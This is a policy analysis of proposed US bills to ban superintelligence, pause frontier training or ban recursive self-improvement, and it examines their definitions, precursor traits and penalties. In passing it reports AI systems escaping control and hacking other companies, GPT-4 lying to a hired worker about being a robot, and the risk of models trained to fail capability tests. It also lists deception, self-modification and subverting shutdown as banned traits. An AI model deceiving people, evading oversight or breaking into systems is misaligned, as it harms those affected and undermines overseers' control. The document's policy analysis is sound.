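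Less drastic measures tend to poll better than either restriction. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. The institute favours stronger AI policy, so its choice of questions may have raised support, and so may the Future of Life Institute's.

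Most of this support is probably shallow. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and it warned that respondents might be forming their opinions on the spot. AI has become a bigger political issue since then, but a campaign against a ban could still change many minds by talking about Chinese competition or the medicines a ban could prevent.

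### Other reasons the 2025 list was broader

Models improved enormously between the two texts, so more people had seen what AI could do. If that was the main reason support grew, demands for a broader slowdown should have gained support too, and among AI company staff they did. The lab employees' petition of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had more than 1,200 signatures by early August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The petition called for tools that could deliberately slow AI if it began to advance beyond human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape it.

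The petition didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it came soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which alarmed people inside the labs. Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at the same time. Even so, Amodei signed this petition and not the 2025 statement. People in his position seem to find a shared slowdown of all frontier AI easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence.

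Growing public concern is a weaker explanation, because the public may have been about as worried in 2023 as it was later. In an August 2023 YouGov survey, 72% of voters wanted to slow down the development and use of AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023). That compares with the 64% in the 2026 poll, although the two questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

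The organisers also had more time to prepare the 2025 text and sought signatures well beyond the technology world. They released a poll on the same day, which gave journalists a second story. The 2023 letter immediately faced doubts about fake names and Musk's money.

Length probably mattered too. Many signatories of the 2023 letter disliked parts of it, and the 2025 statement, a single sentence, gave people less to disagree with. Nate Soares of MIRI signed the 2025 statement although he would have written it differently, because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences. The extinction statement of May 2023 was also a single sentence, and it attracted company heads who had refused to sign the pause letter two months earlier. The extinction statement's wording and its lack of any restriction can explain that difference, but better AI can't, because models had barely changed in those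 two months.

There is still some evidence that the narrow target helped. The launch release quotes eleven signatories from outside the Future of Life Institute, and about eight of them mention AI's benefits or say they want useful AI tools. Moore, for example, wants society to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, which would have been harder for him to say in support of a general pause. But the institute chose which comments to publish, and the 2023 letter had also promised an "AI summer" in which people enjoyed the benefits of existing systems.

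The narrow target probably brought in some people, such as Mowshowitz and perhaps Moore. The other changes could account for most of the rest, and we can't tell from the lists alone how much each contributed.

### Losing supporters when the demand becomes a bill

A bill has to specify details that a statement can leave out, and those details can divide supporters. When Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, some people who had long worried about advanced AI declined to support it.

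Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 letter, came out against the bill on the day of the announcement. He wrote that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps "for a number of years", and that the US certainly needs an AI agency. But he called a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the bill was naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, would let authoritarian governments exploit its rules, and focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on current ones.

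Marcus thus accepts the broader restriction and rejects the narrower one. He objects mainly to how long the ban would last and to the US adopting it alone. Neither feature follows from the ban's narrow target, and the 2025 statement requires neither. His case shows that a narrower target isn't always enough to win support, but it doesn't show that the narrow target itself puts people off.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was more polite. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't say what that approach would be. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, so he may share Marcus's worry about acting alone.

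Dean Ball's reaction to the 2025 statement shows how hard it is to satisfy everyone. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he would have stayed silent if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball objected to the condition that superintelligence must first be proven safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he assumed the condition was there to make the text more acceptable to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. Marcus, by contrast, wants a condition that companies can meet and objects to a permanent ban.

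A bill could address much of what Marcus dislikes by making the ban depend on a matching commitment from China and letting developers try to prove their systems safe. It would also be closer to the deal Steinhauser wants. But some supporters of an outright ban would see the chance to prove superintelligence safe as a loophole, and if China refused to take part, the ban would never take effect.

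## A bill that does both: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Marcus publicly opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, when its sponsors had published only a summary. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill itself, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. A less noticed provision would forbid systems that show certain warning signs, and would probably affect today's AI more than the ban or the pause.

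Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But his post that day asked for "an immediate global PAUSE" on advanced AI. Marcus wrote that he was fine with the post but thought the proposal went too far.

### From the summary to the bill

The bill is narrower than the summary in how it defines superintelligence, but broader in what it does about weaker systems.

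| | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Bill as introduced, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Dangerous abilities | A new agency supervises their removal | Nobody may have a system with any of six precursor traits |
| Acts covered | Developing and deploying | Also possessing and funding, and use inside a company |
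| Pause | "Advanced AI", with no number | Systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations |

The difference in the second row matters most. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, the agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, so a company could presumably keep its model afterwards. Under the bill, merely having a model with those abilities is an offence. Sanders's office came closer to the final text in the press release it issued with the summary, where it promised to ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

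### What counts as superintelligence

The summary's definition fit AGI better than superintelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, a product already on sale met the sponsors' first definition of superintelligence. The summary also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level.

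The bill sets a higher bar, requiring a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That is still well below the 2025 statement's "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. GPT-6 Astra would meet the standard in many more domains if compared with the average adult than if compared with the best expert.

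The result also depends on how the regulator counts domains. Suppose it tests a model in ten domains, and the model beats people in mathematics, programming, law and translation. Four out of ten isn't most, but if the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry, statistics and number theory, the same model beats people in seven out of thirteen and becomes illegal. A statute could prevent this by fixing the list of domains and the human comparison group, or by requiring the department to fix them before anyone starts training.

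According to Congress Docket's summary, S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, defines superintelligence by long periods of autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. The added autonomy condition would exclude a system that answers questions brilliantly but can't carry out a long project by itself. A poorly drawn definition would also do less harm in S. 2938 than in a ban, because S. 2938 mainly requires testing.

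The Act's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This is close to the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, and inspectors couldn't safely test for it either. In the summary, disempowerment included "undermining the U.S. government". A much weaker system might do that by flooding an election with forged recordings, so drafters would be wise to avoid the phrase.

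As the bill is worded, this part of the Act works as a ban on superintelligence, though with a rather low threshold. The summary's wording would have made it a ban on AGI.

### The precursor traits

Under the bill, a precursor trait is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill names six of these traits, according to Del Schlangen's November article on the introduced text in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reports three more: a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system with any one of the six would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy.

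The phrase "could lead to" doesn't specify a probability, so it could cover long memory, skill at programming and cheap chips. This matters little if the six traits are the whole list. But if they are only examples, nobody can tell in advance which other traits count, which is a serious problem in a criminal law.

The US Supreme Court struck down similar wording in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The federal law in that case imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for certain crimes. It named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes that use explosives, then added any conduct with "a serious potential risk" of injury to someone. The court found the added clause too vague to enforce. The Act's sponsors would be safest deleting "could lead to" and relying on the list.

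The list has its own weakness, because it sets no threshold for most of the traits. By contrast, EU law restricts sales to the public of hydrogen peroxide, an ingredient of home-made bombs, only above a concentration of 12%, so hairdressers and households can still buy weaker solutions. A "capacity to deceive humans" has no such cut-off, even though a chatbot that can tell a convincing lie when asked is far less worrying than one that can fool its developer's safety team for months.

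### Four systems under the bill

Applying the text to real systems shows how far it reaches.

| System | Superintelligence? | Precursor trait? | At or above 10²⁵ operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Arguable | Very probably | Almost certainly |
| GPT-4 (2023) | No | Probably, since it deceived a person in a test | Yes, by outside estimates |
| ESM3, a protein model (2024) | No | Possibly, if it could help design a toxin | No |
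| Pluribus, a poker program (2019) | No | Yes, if bluffing counts | No |

In the GPT-4 test that OpenAI described in 2023, the model tried to get a hired worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Pluribus beat professional poker players partly by bluffing, and would have cost less than $150 in cloud computing to train. No prosecutor would bring a case over Pluribus, but a law shouldn't rely on prosecutors to ignore its plain wording.

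Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it very probably has the same ability, which alone would make it illegal under the bill.

Schlangen relies more on the research trait. People could argue about whether the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors said in their September press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading labs are developing now.

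The point about "automate" is weaker than it looks. The bill refers to automating "the process", which could mean the entire process, and METR found that AI can't yet do the most important parts without people. A press release also isn't law, though a prosecutor would certainly quote it. Schlangen's conclusion still seems right, because the hacking trait alone is enough.

The research trait is also hard to apply to a single model. METR measured how fast Anthropic improves its AI with its own researchers, chips and internal models. A hobbyist with one computer could speed up AI progress very little with the same models. A drafter could instead apply the trait to a project, so that the restriction starts when a company's progress passes a stated speed. The regulator could measure that speed, and customers who use the model for other work would be unaffected.

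The objection that a nominally narrow ban acts as a halt on the frontier if anything understates the effect of the Act as written, because its precursor provision also forbids possessing and deploying existing frontier models. OpenAI would have to withdraw Astra, and a hospital that used it would have to stop. People who had downloaded a strong open model could be breaking the law by keeping the file. The 2023 letter would have left existing products on the market, and even MIRI's draft lets people go on using existing models. Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI, since most narrow tools would survive.

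The sponsors may not intend this, because they wrote in their summary that the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. A company must possess a model while removing an ability from it, so the prohibition makes sense only with a grace period or an exemption for supervised repairs.

### The pause and the permits that follow

The pause is easier to classify. It works as a training pause and would start at once. Stan takes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations from the sponsors' section-by-section explanation of the bill. This threshold is about half the number of operations that outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, and a thirtieth of the number in the example run for 2026. The European Union uses the same threshold, but only to trigger duties such as testing.

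DeepSeek-V3 used less than a third of the limit, so companies could keep training models of that size. If training became three times as efficient every year, a run just under the limit would match today's run of 3×10²⁶ operations after about three years, or after about eighteen months if it became ten times as efficient every year. So if the department took as long to set up as some agencies have, companies could match that run without exceeding the limit.

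The pause would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. "Fully staffed" is a poor condition, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving a few posts empty. The bill could instead name which officials must be in place and which rules they must have issued. MeriTalk reported in September that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules, which would probably take longer, but the sponsors' summary gives that job to the new department.

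After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter, a kind of operating licence, from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. This is a licensing regime, somewhere between a ban and a pause. Because approval is required only before public release, a developer could already have used the finished model for its own research for months. According to the summary, the agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, which would partly close this gap.

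It's unclear what the department would license, though. The ban on precursor traits seems to have no end date. If it stayed in force after the pause, a company could get a charter and still be unable to release any model that can deceive a person or help someone break into a computer. In practice the department would have to ignore the list of traits or interpret it very loosely, and a law with prison sentences shouldn't depend on either.

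### Penalties and the state of mind they require

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of their charter.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Schlangen points out in Reason. In American law, a person is usually reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Covering recklessness suits superintelligence because a developer is more likely to create it by taking chances than by setting out to break the law. If the penalties required intent, they would not apply to a company that hoped its next model would fall just short of superintelligence.

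But a recklessness standard combined with a vague list of traits gives companies a reason not to test their models. A company that tests for hacking ability and finds some can no longer say it didn't know about the risk. The bill needs to require testing and give some protection to developers who report a bad result promptly and stop.

The word "fund" raises a similar problem for investors. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it had met its own threshold for AI R&D automation. An investor who read that and then bought newly issued shares might be funding a system with the first precursor trait, and would find it hard to claim they didn't know.

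Dissolution would frighten a large company more than any plausible fine, but a wrongful dissolution would be hard to reverse. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its criminal conviction in 2002, and most of its 28,000 American employees had gone by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005. Prosecutors might hesitate to seek dissolution over a doubtful precursor trait. Smaller penalties that they would actually use, such as an immediate order to stop a training run, may deter companies better.

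### The duty to seek agreements

The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The summary also mentions export controls and coordination with allies. These provisions support the superintelligence ban and include no request that other countries join the pause.

The domestic restrictions would take effect without waiting for an international agreement, which is the main reason Marcus gives for opposing the bill. The US would give up little by banning superintelligence before other countries do, as long as nobody is about to build it. But it would give up a great deal immediately by banning its strongest existing models, and it would have less to offer China in return for matching limits.

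### The case for acting on early signs

The sponsors argue that AI companies have already shown they can't control their products. In Roll Call, Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies make more advanced systems when their leaders admit to losing control of their current ones. He compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The sponsors want frontier development to stop, so on this view, if the bill covers today's frontier models, that is intentional rather than a drafting error.

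The precursor traits in particular have a better justification. If a law triggered only by superintelligence may apply too late, AI research is the natural place to act earlier, because automating it could leave less time for every other decision.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. If there are 300 leading researchers now, a hundredfold increase would give the company the equivalent of 30,000.

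Better software makes the automated researchers more productive, but each new improvement is harder to find. In Forethought's model, progress keeps speeding up if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. Progress could then move faster than society can prepare and adapt, even without new chips.

Broad wording also makes evasion harder. The 1994 assault weapons ban identified many of the rifles it covered by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, so manufacturers removed those features and sold otherwise similar guns. Developers could similarly evade a narrow test of AI ability by training a model to fail it.

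This is a good reason for a law to respond to early signs, but a much weaker reason to make every early sign a crime. Forethought's argument applies to AI that does research, and has little bearing on whether a chatbot can deceive someone. It also concerns full automation, whereas the bill's first trait covers acceleration as well. A statute could require a developer to report the first signs, stop using the model for AI research once acceleration reaches a measured level, and give up the model only when that level is close to dangerous. The Act instead applies its harshest response at every one of these stages.

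### Who endorsed it and who opposed it

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, thought the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He called a ban positive "for the foreseeable future", a slightly weaker position than the bill's permanent ban.

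Marcus opposed the bill but would accept a temporary pause. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it and wanted something more measured. In a statement from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), Daniel Castro, now its president, called it "a profound mistake" to ban advances in AI. He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families.

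Castro was responding to the September announcement. His description of the bill is fairly accurate, but only because the bill covers precursor traits as well as superintelligence. He also has to explain why these benefits outweigh the risks that the bill's supporters at the labs describe, and saying that advanced AI raises "real questions" doesn't do that.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's report, and it had not become law by early December. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) reported that Sanders had again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it hasn't passed lapses. Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to introduce the Act again, which gives them a chance to rewrite it.

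### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

Casar has already suggested a smaller bill, which would ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace. According to Reason, he said in an interview released on 11 November that this "skinny bill" would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican support. The ban would last "until we have better control".

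Rep. Ro Khanna of California had a similar plan five weeks earlier. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban building AI that improves itself until the federal government had safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for violators (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a comprehensive bill on the AI industry. Casar wants to pass the ban separately, which should make it easier to win over members who dislike the rest of Khanna's bill.

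Such a ban falls between the two restrictions. It would forbid a way of doing research, whatever the size of the model, and would probably last until conditions improved. Hospitals and programmers could keep using their current tools, and companies could keep training larger models as long as people did enough of the research. Unlike a pure training pause, the ban would cover using finished models to build their successors, where METR found most of the recent acceleration.

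The scope of the ban depends on what "self-improvement" means. Asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term only once and does not define it. If the term covers only AI that works with no human help, the ban would not affect the present acceleration of AI research, but including any AI that helps with that research would forbid the coding assistants that every lab uses.

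Requiring a person to approve each step might not settle this, because approval could become a formality at the pace of modern AI research. Someone approving 200 changes in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. A limit on how much AI may speed up a company's progress would be harder to satisfy only on paper, but the regulator would need the company's internal data to apply it.

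### Anthropic's draft

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). The draft would let evaluators work without a licence and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

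| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Superintelligence, a precursor trait or 10²⁵ operations | AI that builds better AI, not yet defined | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model |
| Burden of proof | On the developer for approval; on prosecutors for a crime | Undecided | On the government |
| Duration | Permanent ban; pause until the department is ready | Until control improves | As long as a court order lasts |
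| Today's frontier models | Very probably illegal | Legal to sell; some research use might be illegal | Legal unless a court blocks them |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Casar's priority for the next Congress | Under revision after the leak |

Anthropic's draft stops nothing until the government wins in court, so it is neither a superintelligence ban nor a training pause. Its advantages are that it would rarely block a harmless system and that a judge would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them for political reasons.

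"Imminent" is the most troublesome word in it. A model that speeds up AI research may not cause a catastrophe itself, but may help build another model that causes one a year later. The government might be unable to show an imminent risk until the later model existed, and by then it could be too late. Even a 20% chance of catastrophe, which would justify stopping almost any other product, might not be enough if the court required the government to prove that catastrophe was likely.

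American courts can issue emergency orders within days, so much of the delay would come from gathering evidence. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. A government that had to prove its case would need at least that much access before any dispute began, along with staff who could interpret the evidence.

In his November essay, Amodei called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which go further than the leaked draft. These limits would apply before anyone had proved that a catastrophe was coming, so Anthropic would have to change both the test in its draft and the wording on state laws to match what its chief executive now says he wants.
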